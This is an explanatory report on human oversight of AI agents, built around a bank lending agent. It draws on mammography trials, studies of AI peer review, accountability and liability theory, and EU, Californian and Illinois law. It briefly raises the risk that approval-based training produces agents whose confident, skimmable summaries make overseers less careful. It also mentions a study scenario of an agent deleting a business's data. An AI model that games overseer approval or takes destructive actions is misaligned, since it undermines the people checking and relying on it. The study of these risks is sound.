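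Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's operators did not face. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signs of user approval. A tired overseer approves confident, easily skimmed summaries, so training could favor agents that produce them, and those summaries would make the next overseer less careful. The risk is plausible, but the paper presents it as a potential one and gives no case of a company's agent demonstrably changing in this way.

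Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will simply adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts and asks the user to authorise the action, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. They partly accept that better explanations and logs would solve the problem, but point out that a tired person doesn't read logs carefully and that an explanation can itself create unjustified trust. They say the claim that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary assumes progress nobody has demonstrated. They add that training on human approval can't replace oversight if the people giving approval have stopped checking.

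The paper identifies real obstacles, but the evidence for its central claim is uneven. It reports no new experiment, and much of the research it cites on lost skill studied people who used AI rather than people whose job was to oversee it. One cited study measured reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, which is a different task from supervising a lending agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the same gap across the field, where most work is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

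Mitchell and colleagues also compare today's oversight with good oversight, but an employer may be choosing between today's oversight and none. An analyst who checks the agent half-heartedly probably keeps more of her skill than one who has moved to another department. And a lost skill matters only if somebody will need it again, so the argument is strongest where the AI will sometimes fail badly and a person has to take over. It is weak for work such as sorting invoices, where the bank could rerun the software the next day.

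### Breast-cancer screening

Breast cancer screening shows what happens when a health service removes some human checks from real decisions. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. If they disagree, or both see something suspicious, a further discussion settles whether to recall the woman for more tests. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, this process makes screening more accurate and keeps recalls low, but it takes a lot of radiologists' time, and radiologists are scarce.

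The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists supported by AI found 29% more cancers with a 44% lower reading workload.

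The number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, is a better test of screening than the number of cancers it finds, because some of the cancers found might never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported interval cancer results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

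| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% drop in interval cancers could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% drop to an 18% rise, which narrowly rules out the 20% rise the researchers had decided in advance would be unacceptable. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. So replacing the second radiologist for most women caused no detectable harm and probably did some good. AJMC, a managed-care journal, quotes Gommers as saying that radiologists could spend the time saved on other clinical work, which might shorten waiting times.

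MASAI cannot show whether the remaining radiologist was necessary, because at least one person read every mammogram. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial that ran two procedures in parallel on the same 31,301 women. One was standard double reading. In the other, the AI declared low-risk mammograms normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, 19,917 mammograms, or almost two-thirds, had no human reading in the AI procedure.

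The AI procedure found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for double reading, and reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. But it recalled 14.8% more women, too many to pass the trial's test for being no worse than standard practice. On these figures, it found about 30 more cancers and recalled about 220 more women.

The AI procedure automatically cleared the women with low-risk mammograms, so every recall came from a mammogram that two radiologists had read with the AI's help. The extra recalls are therefore not a reason to have people read the low-risk mammograms. The problem may be how radiologists respond to the AI's marks, as it was with the chest X-rays. Recalls increased only in ordinary digital mammography and stayed stable in tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast.

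There are still reasons to keep a human reader. In the study of software versions, the older version, numbered 1.7 like the one in MASAI, gave a score below 10 to 12.9% of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have been responsible for those women. The newer version reduced the share to 6.5%, leaving fewer cancers for that radiologist to catch. But neither version gave the top score to more than about 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, so a low score does not rule out cancer.

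Other reasons for human control have little to do with accuracy. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the Spanish researchers want further study of the legal and safety questions raised by unread mammograms, and of whether patients would still trust the process. Nobody would have looked at these mammograms, which would matter to a woman whose cancer the software missed.

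British researchers have been more cautious. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three senior readers looked again. This arrangement uses the AI to catch human errors while keeping the first readings independent, but it saves no reading time. A much larger English trial will test whether software can replace the second reader (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). It will cover nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

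An AI can also direct doctors to patients whom an ordinary reading of their scans has cleared. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial in which an AI identified women at high risk despite negative mammograms. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. Much of this difference is due to the MRI itself, but a hospital cannot offer one to everybody, and the AI's choice of whom to scan was evidently useful.

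### When a person does improve the result

People help most when they have information that the AI lacks. The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments because it contained facts that were not in the X-ray. Similarly, a loan officer who has visited a bakery and seen the queue has information that is not in the loan file. If she has only the file, she is reviewing the same evidence as the agent, usually more slowly. An information advantage can disappear quickly, because an employer can often give the AI what it lacks, such as the loan officer's notes.

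People also help when the AI makes mistakes that an expert can recognise. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of 82 papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human review on 48.6% of papers. The AI reviewers raised significant problems more often than any human reviewer did, but the scientists found that some of their criticisms were factually wrong or unclear. An editor who forwarded an AI review without reading it could ask authors to fix errors they had not made.

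A trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, supports the same conclusion. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 46.6% of the committee members who answered a survey thought the AI review had found problems that a person would have struggled to catch, while 49.4% thought it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the submission. The others may have weighed the AI review and disagreed, or they may have already made up their minds. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.2, the model used in the trial, so the share of problems that only people catch may have fallen.

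Checking has to be much easier than doing the work again. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who has not answered a lawsuit, often over a debt. A reviewer has to confirm that the creditor's documents meet a list of requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers who used an AI tool that cited the relevant passages were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than people working unaided and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They could check the AI's answers against the cited passages. Because the published comparison is with unaided people, it does not show whether the reviewers improved on the tool.

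*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did alone. They also did better with an AI than by themselves on questions the AI could not solve, so they weren't just copying its answers. Perhaps a wrong answer still contained a useful step or prompted them to think of a better answer. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a stronger one would leave people less to add.

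These people were solving the problem with the AI rather than approving or rejecting a finished answer. The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Those experiments may have differed in other ways that could explain the better results. But the finding fits the radiology result, in which sending each case to either a person or the AI worked better than having a person second-guess the AI on every case.

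Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than knowledge of the tool. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings if they were experts in the field the software was for. Coding skill did not have the same effect. People who choose to use an agent in their own field may differ in other ways, but the finding is a reason to have an experienced lender, rather than the person who is best with software, supervise the lending agent.

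Nearly all these studies measure accuracy on ordinary cases, but people are also needed when the AI stops working or meets a situation it was not built for. Gaube and colleagues call taking over at that point "handover" and distinguish it from detecting errors in single outputs. Handover requires people who can still do the job. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled a plane they could have kept in the air. A bank that wants to be able to operate for a week without its agent needs analysts who regularly assess loans from scratch, because approving the agent's recommendations would not give them that practice.

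People can also control an AI without looking at every case. Gaube and colleagues describe *systemic oversight*, in which someone watches the system's overall behaviour and has it corrected or retrained. This avoids much of what makes individual review a formality. At an error rate of 0.1%, an analyst who reviews loans one by one meets an error every five weeks and has no reason to expect one on any given day. A colleague who examines a year's 10,000 loans together has ten errors to find, and if eight of them involve self-employed applicants, she has a good chance of noticing the pattern. Her review comes too late for an applicant who was wrongly refused months earlier, so the bank would still want a person to look at the individual decisions that it cannot correct later.

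## Who answers for mistakes in AI-assisted work?

A bank may have good reason to keep a person in charge of lending even if she doesn't make the decisions more accurate. If an AI agent wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant will want somebody to explain the refusal and put it right. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) takes its definition of *accountability* from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, who describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a boss. The actor has to explain and justify what happened, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

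An AI agent can explain a decision, often fluently, but it has no savings, job or licence to lose. The bank can retrain it or switch it off, which may prevent further mistakes but doesn't penalise anybody for the one already made. The agent's explanation also doesn't commit the bank to anything unless somebody with authority takes responsibility for it. The applicant gains little by showing that the explanation is wrong unless somebody who hears him can change the decision. Even an agent that makes fewer mistakes than any analyst could still leave a hundred applicants a year with nobody to turn to.

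This is an argument for having a person answer for the decisions, but that person doesn't necessarily have to make each one. A head of lending could answer for thousands of loans she never saw if she can find out how the agent made its decisions and can reverse them. Accountability requires a person to decide each case only when answering for it afterwards would be too late, or when nobody could reconstruct the reasons for the decision.

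### Four kinds of responsibility

| Kind | What it depends on | Who judges | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | What the person knew and could have done differently | Anyone affected, and the person's own conscience | Blame, guilt, an apology |
| Professional responsibility | Whether the person met the standards of the profession | A professional body or a court | A reprimand, a fine, loss of a licence |
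| Legal liability | The legal rule, which may not require fault | A court | Compensation, a fine, an order to stop |
| Accountability inside a firm | The duties that the firm has assigned | Managers and the board | A lost bonus, retraining, dismissal |

A bank can owe compensation for an error that none of its staff could have prevented, and an analyst who signs loan files without reading them may deserve blame even if every loan is repaid.

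Professionals usually stay responsible for work they hand to a machine. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a document citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge did not object to the use of AI, but lawyers have a duty to check what they file. These lawyers had enough control to prevent the mistake, because they could have looked up the cases in minutes.

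### When nobody is to blame

A *responsibility gap* arises when something goes wrong and nobody can fairly be blamed. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create such gaps. Blame normally requires knowledge and control, and the operator of a machine that changes with experience may be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias argued that society must either accept these gaps or stop using the machines, and he thought stopping was unrealistic.

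Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large organisations had this trouble long before machine learning. So many people contribute to a decision that each has a good excuse, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. AI involves even more people and makes the process harder to understand. At the bank, a developer trains the agent, a technician connects it to the customer records, a manager sets the limit on risk and an analyst signs. All four could act reasonably and the bank could still refuse a sound applicant.

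Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a gap in culpability and distinguish it from three other gaps. A doctor may be unable to explain her own diagnosis to a patient because she relied on software she doesn't understand. Citizens may get no explanation from a public agency because a private contractor designed the system. Engineers may not regard preventing harm as part of their job. Finding somebody to blame would not fix any of these three problems. But when there is a gap in culpability, people who expect to escape blame have less reason to take care, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

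Gaps in culpability are probably smaller than they look. A bank cannot predict which loans its agent will get wrong, but if it knows that the error rate is 1%, it can predict about a hundred errors in 10,000 loans. It chose to accept those errors and can fairly be held responsible for that choice. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones, epistemic (knowledge-related) responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Separating knowledge from control is useful in practice because better records can help a bank find out who caused an error, but they won't help if the person it blames could not have prevented it.

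Nyholm and Lang propose that the people involved in using opaque medical AI fill the gaps by voluntarily taking on some moral responsibility for harm, even though, strictly speaking, they are not to blame. A hospital director who does this gives the patient somebody to question. But taking responsibility means little if it has no consequences for the director and changes nothing for the patient.

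### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite failure is to blame someone who had little control. Elish (2019) calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a complex system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation and the people who designed and ran it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident but had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error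 in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects to blaming only them.

A person in a crumple zone may be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Investigators concluded that the driver had been distracted by her phone, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The same could happen in less dramatic work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse who now has to check a medical chatbot and is blamed when she fails to notice that it has recommended a dangerous medicine.

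Experiments suggest that people shift blame in this way even without news coverage to encourage them. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, gave about 1,800 people stories about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. None of the stories revealed which member had caused the mistake or gave evidence against the human. Across four studies, participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even if they had to imagine being the human. The difference seemed to arise because they saw the AI as less autonomous. The mistakes were imagined, with no penalty attached.

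People can also blame the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as an AI agent deleting a business's data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

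Three participants started from the same division of fault in one case, and two of them show how far the results could differ.

| Party | Original share | Participant who moved the AI's share to the deployer | Participant who moved it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Deployer | 40% | 55% | 30% |
| User | 35% | 35% | 45% |
| AI system | 15% | – | – |

In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received a larger share of the blame. Scaling up everyone's share to total 100% would also have this effect, but in 27% of judgements the victim's or user's share rose by more than scaling would explain. If the victim in the table had lost $100,000, an increase in his fault from 10% to 25% would reduce his compensation from $90,000 to $75,000 under the usual American rule. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any fault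 gets no compensation.

### Matching control to accountability

Both failures separate control from accountability, so a sensible principle is to keep the two together. People should answer for harm they could have prevented, and they should not be able to pass the blame to someone who could not have prevented it.

Suppose the bank gives an analyst two minutes to review each of the agent's decisions, so that she reviews 240 in an eight-hour day. At an error rate of 1%, two or three of them are wrong. If a proper check takes half an hour, she might notice only one error in five however hard she tries, and would miss about two a day. A colleague who approved everything unread would miss all of them, which is only 1.25 times as many. A bank that punished analysts for each miss would therefore mostly be punishing bad luck.

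The analyst can fairly answer for what she can catch in two minutes, such as a bank statement that isn't in the applicant's name. The manager who set the pace should answer for the rest. If the bank wants the analyst to answer for the whole decision, it has to give her half an hour per file, and it would then need fifteen analysts to do the work one does now. Time alone may not be enough. Gaube and colleagues note that an overseer needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it. If a supervisor routinely reverses the analyst's rejections, she lacks that power, however long she spends on each file.

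A bank could reply that the analyst agreed to sign and knew what a signature means. If she could have refused or reported the problem without losing her job, she would be accountable for keeping quiet about an impossible workload, but not for each error she missed. Managers could also try to use the principle to escape accountability by staying ignorant of how the agent works, so control has to include what people could have found out and changed. A manager who chose the software and set the two-minute limit had plenty of control over the errors, even if he never opened a file.

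### How firms divide authority and blame

Real workplaces often fail this test. *From Tool to Agent*, an interview study of 16 American workers who used AI in healthcare, finance and management, found that the AI had a different role in each field.

| Role of the AI | Who decided | What workers answered for | What workers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant (healthcare) | The worker | Their own decisions | To know when the AI might be unreliable |
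| Arbiter (finance) | The AI | Explaining the AI's decisions to customers | Reasons they could pass on, and a way to correct cases |
| Manager (management) | The AI, by default | Any departure from its instructions | To see and challenge patterns in how it assigned work |

The mismatch between responsibility and control was clearest among the bank workers. One said of refused loans, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another could only apologise when the system approved one customer and refused another in a very similar situation. Two branch managers said they would have been more lenient about bankruptcies that followed medical bills or natural disasters, but the system gave them little opportunity to record the circumstances or change the result.

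Workers managed by an AI formally kept some discretion but had to justify exercising it. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". People in that position may follow advice they think is wrong, because only disagreeing with it puts them at risk.

Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these arrangements are. Each AI role also appeared in only one field, so some of the differences may come from banking or medicine rather than from the role itself. The bank workers mostly faced unhappy customers, which is much milder than losing a licence or going to court.

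Firms can also blur accountability by what they call the AI. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The researchers then gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

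The label had no detectable effect on the main outcomes across all 813 managers in the analysis, but it did have an effect among managers whose organisations already had agents on the organisation chart.

| Outcome among these managers | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (1 is perfect) | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another review, at a possible cost to themselves | 50% | +22 points |
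| Share of accountability they assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Share they assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points |

These managers checked the work less well and wanted someone else to check it again. Wiles and colleagues call this an accountability wedge, because managers assign responsibility to a system that cannot bear consequences. Krass says in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that staff at one firm with an agent named Kevin would ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

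The finding is useful but fragile. If 23% of the managers in the experiment came from such organisations, each group had only about 60 of them. The researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the organisations, so these managers may differ from others in ways that affect the result. Other versions of the study report slightly different effects. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), for example, reports an 18% drop in errors found.

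The managers shifted accountability to the AI, while the participants in the experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues shifted it to the human, but the comparisons were different. The participants compared an AI teammate with a human one, whereas the managers' answers show the effect of calling an AI an employee instead of a tool. People may blame an AI less than they would blame a human colleague, but more when it has a name and a job title than when it is presented as a tool.

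Dunham (2026) reports in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that Wiles recommends having a named person own every agent and answer for its mistakes. This would close the gap in accountability, but the owner could also be blamed for mistakes they had no power to prevent. The owner therefore needs the power to restrict the agent or switch it off.

### What courts have decided

Courts have so far been unreceptive to firms that blame their software. Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a passenger, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and treated the chatbot's statements like any others on the airline's website. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should generally treat an AI agent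 as the legal agent of whoever deploys it, making the deployer responsible in the same way that a company is responsible for an employee who signs contracts in its name.

A German appeal court in Hamm reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. A cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot had told users that the two doctors who ran the clinic were specialists in aesthetic medicine, a title they did not hold. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the court ordered the clinic to stop the false statements. According to DLA Piper (2026), the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and held the doctors responsible regardless of what data had gone into it. The court gave permission to appeal, so the ruling is not final.

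Later that month, a Munich court held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishing companies to fraud, according to ORF Middle East. Google plans to appeal. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes Google's defence, which was that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this defence, partly because only Google could correct the system, ASIS International reports. That fits the principle of matching accountability to control, since readers who doubt a summary still cannot fix it.

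All three cases concern false statements to the public that no employee had approved first. They therefore make it risky for a bank to deny responsibility for its lending agent's mistakes, but they don't settle how a court would divide the blame between the bank, the developer and an analyst who had two minutes to check.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

Economists usually approach liability by asking first how to prevent harm at the lowest cost, and then who deserves blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the work of the legal economist Steven Shavell to AI. The party that can reduce expected harm most cheaply should bear the loss, because it then has a reason to act. If several parties can each reduce the harm, all of them need to bear some liability, or those who bear none will do too little to prevent it.

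Suppose a hundred banks use the same agent, and it misreads the income of seasonal workers. The errors cost each bank and its customers €20,000 a year, or €2 million across all the banks. The table gives illustrative costs of preventing these errors.

| Who acts | What they do | Yearly cost across all the banks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Corrects the agent and maintains the correction | €200,000 |
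| Banks | Send seasonal workers' applications to a specialist | €800,000 |
| Analysts | Reread every payslip | €3,000,000 |

If the developer bears the loss, it will spend €200,000 to avoid paying €2 million, whereas the banks would spend four times as much for the same result. Making analysts reread every payslip would cost more than the errors do. In principle, liable banks could split the cost of the correction by paying the developer €2,000 each. But each bank would prefer the others to pay, and the applicants, who bear part of the loss, have no contract with the developer.

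The answer is different for other mistakes. If the developer tested the agent only on personal loans and a bank uses it for business loans, the bank is the party that could most easily have prevented the resulting errors. If the agent warns that a payslip is illegible and an analyst dismisses the warning, she could have prevented the error in seconds. *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly holds the agent's provider responsible for actions outside the agent's authorisation and for missing logs, and the account holder responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings. *Operational Agency* (2026) would judge developers by their design choices and users by what they knew, or could have known, about the system's risks.

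According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, however, current law often exposes the supervisor who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the faulty component that caused the error.

There is a case for giving workers a personal stake in mistakes. In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers check too little because they consider only their own losses, so a larger stake would make them check more. But an analyst cannot pay for a €500,000 loan that fails, and raising a penalty beyond the amount that would ruin her doesn't deter her any further. Fear could also make her refuse sound applicants, since people will rarely trace a wrongful refusal back to her. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees cause at work, a rule known as vicarious liability. Nguyen and colleagues note that applying this rule to AI agents would stop firms from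 using an agent's autonomy as an excuse and remove one incentive to replace staff with software.

### When could insurance replace a signature?

Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Nguyen and colleagues trace part of the argument for this rule to a 1944 opinion by the California judge Roger Traynor, who reasoned that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost across all their customers. The European Union will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026. Victims will have to show that the product was defective, and the rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but not a purely financial loss such as a wrongly refused loan. No American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI.

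If a bank did have to pay for every error, it could compare the cost of compensation with the cost of human review. In the earlier loan example, an error costs €2,000 and the agent is wrong 1% of the time, so compensation averages €20 a loan. With a reviewer, the average cost rises to €37.90, made up of €20 for the review, €9.90 for correct decisions she changes to wrong ones and €8 for errors she misses. Even if an insurer added 30% to the cost of compensation, insurance would cost €26 a loan, which is still less than review. For self-employed applicants, where the error rate is 6.4%, compensation alone would cost €128 a loan, and review would reduce the total to about €81. A liable bank would therefore keep reviewers where they save money, even without a rule that somebody sign every loan.

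This works only if money can make up for the loss and victims claim compensation. A refused applicant seldom knows that the bank should have accepted him, so the bank would pay for far fewer errors than it made unless a regulator audited its decisions. The firm also has to be able to pay, which is why *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents may have to insure themselves or post a bond. This is difficult for insurers because a faulty update to one widely used agent could produce claims from a hundred banks in the same week. Full insurance also weakens the bank's reason to prevent errors, so an insurer would probably make the bank bear part of each loss and raise its premiums after a bad year.

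An insurance payout does not provide an explanation for a decision or reverse it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term *legal solutionism* for the belief that new liability rules could close every responsibility gap. A patient whose doctor can't explain a diagnosis still has no explanation after an insurer pays. Insurance also doesn't satisfy a law that requires human review. For most loans, a head of lending with the power to reopen cases could explain and reverse decisions without anyone having to sign each loan. Reopening a case may come too late when a home has been repossessed, because another family might already be living there.

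## What human control does the law require?

A bank that insures itself against its AI agent's mistakes must still obey any law that gives a person a role in its decisions. These laws vary widely in how much human involvement they require. The table lists the main types, from strictest to weakest.

| What the law demands | Example | Must a person consider each case first? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the role | Illinois's law on AI therapy | Yes, because a person does the work |
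| A human decision before anything happens | California's SB 947, for dismissals that rely primarily on software | Yes |
| Human review afterwards | Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | No, a person looks only if someone asks |
| Oversight by design | Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act | No, except when AI identifies people at a distance |
| Notice alone | California's rule on layoffs caused by AI | No |

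A law that requires only notice leaves the decision to the organisation. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that California employers will have to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, a relocation or a termination. Workers can then protest or look for a lawyer, but the rule doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision.

### Reserving a role for people or opening it to AI

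Illinois enacted a law on AI in therapy in August 2025. A licensed therapist there may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. The therapist also has to review and approve any treatment plan that the AI drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

The ban applies however well an AI performs, so one that got better results than every therapist in the state would remain illegal until legislators changed the law. That suits people who object to AI therapy on principle, and Friis and Riley found that family therapist was among the jobs Americans thought most repugnant to automate. The ban is less suitable for people who only distrust today's chatbots, because it could outlast their reason for supporting it.

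A law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 bars California lawyers from delegating core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. By contrast, the New York judge who fined two lawyers over cases that ChatGPT had invented did not object to their using AI. The California law protects clients from invented cases, but it could also make them pay for hours of drafting that a machine could do well.

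Utah, by contrast, began a pilot in January 2026 in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a doctor approving each one. The task is a sensible choice, because a doctor has already decided that the patient needs the medicine, and the pilot excludes riskier drugs such as opioids. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone.

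Those checks can rule out a system that often makes serious errors, but they could miss one that makes them occasionally. If the doctors find no serious error in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That might be tolerable if an error means a day's delay at the pharmacy. If it means a hospital stay, the state would need to check several thousand renewals, or keep sampling them after the doctors' review ends.

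### Oversight by design in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems are used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops or sells the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a lending agent to assess personal loans is the deployer of a high-risk system.

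Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, who has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
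- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces
- stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The bank must also monitor the agent, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it may endanger people's health, safety or rights. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and the bank must tell applicants that it is using one to help decide about them. A bank fulfils the general duty to monitor by following the governance rules that already apply to financial firms.

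Neither article requires an analyst to approve each loan. The Act therefore allows the systemic oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe, in which someone monitors the agent's overall behaviour. A bank whose agent outperforms its analysts doesn't have to hold the agent's decisions for their approval.

The same flexibility makes the duty easy to fulfil on paper. The Act sets no minimum time per case, so it is still unclear whether an analyst with two minutes per file has "the necessary support". The analyst must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but a person can know about this tendency and still give in to it after many files. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies point to an organisation chart and assume that this is enough. Such a chart doesn't show whether the person with authority has ever used it.

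Article 14 makes one exception for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do some of its worst harm. When police use such a system on recorded footage, Article 26 separately forbids them from relying on its output alone for a decision that harms someone's legal position.

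### What the 2026 amendments changed

Almost none of these oversight duties apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone uses and a year later for regulated products. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which would have made compliance far more expensive than planned.

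Accounts of the change give different adoption dates, probably because several bodies had to act. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council decided on 29 June, according to a footnote in the European Union's official text. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. Duties that already applied, such as the bans on certain uses of AI, continue without a break, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) points out.

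The amending regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but by delaying their start date it gave more systems time to qualify for an exemption. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If the bank puts its agent into service in November 2027, it could keep using it indefinitely without the oversight that Article 26 requires. The exemption also covers other copies of the same type and model, even if customers buy them later. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption is temporary, and they have to comply by 2 August 2030.

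The exemption's effect on AI agents depends on what counts as a significant change in design. Developers replace the models inside their agents every few months. If a new model counts as a significant change, the bank would soon lose the exemption. If it doesn't, the bank could run a far more capable agent in 2030 under an exemption meant for the 2027 version. Providers may also hold back improvements to keep the exemption, and applicants would then get neither better software nor better oversight.

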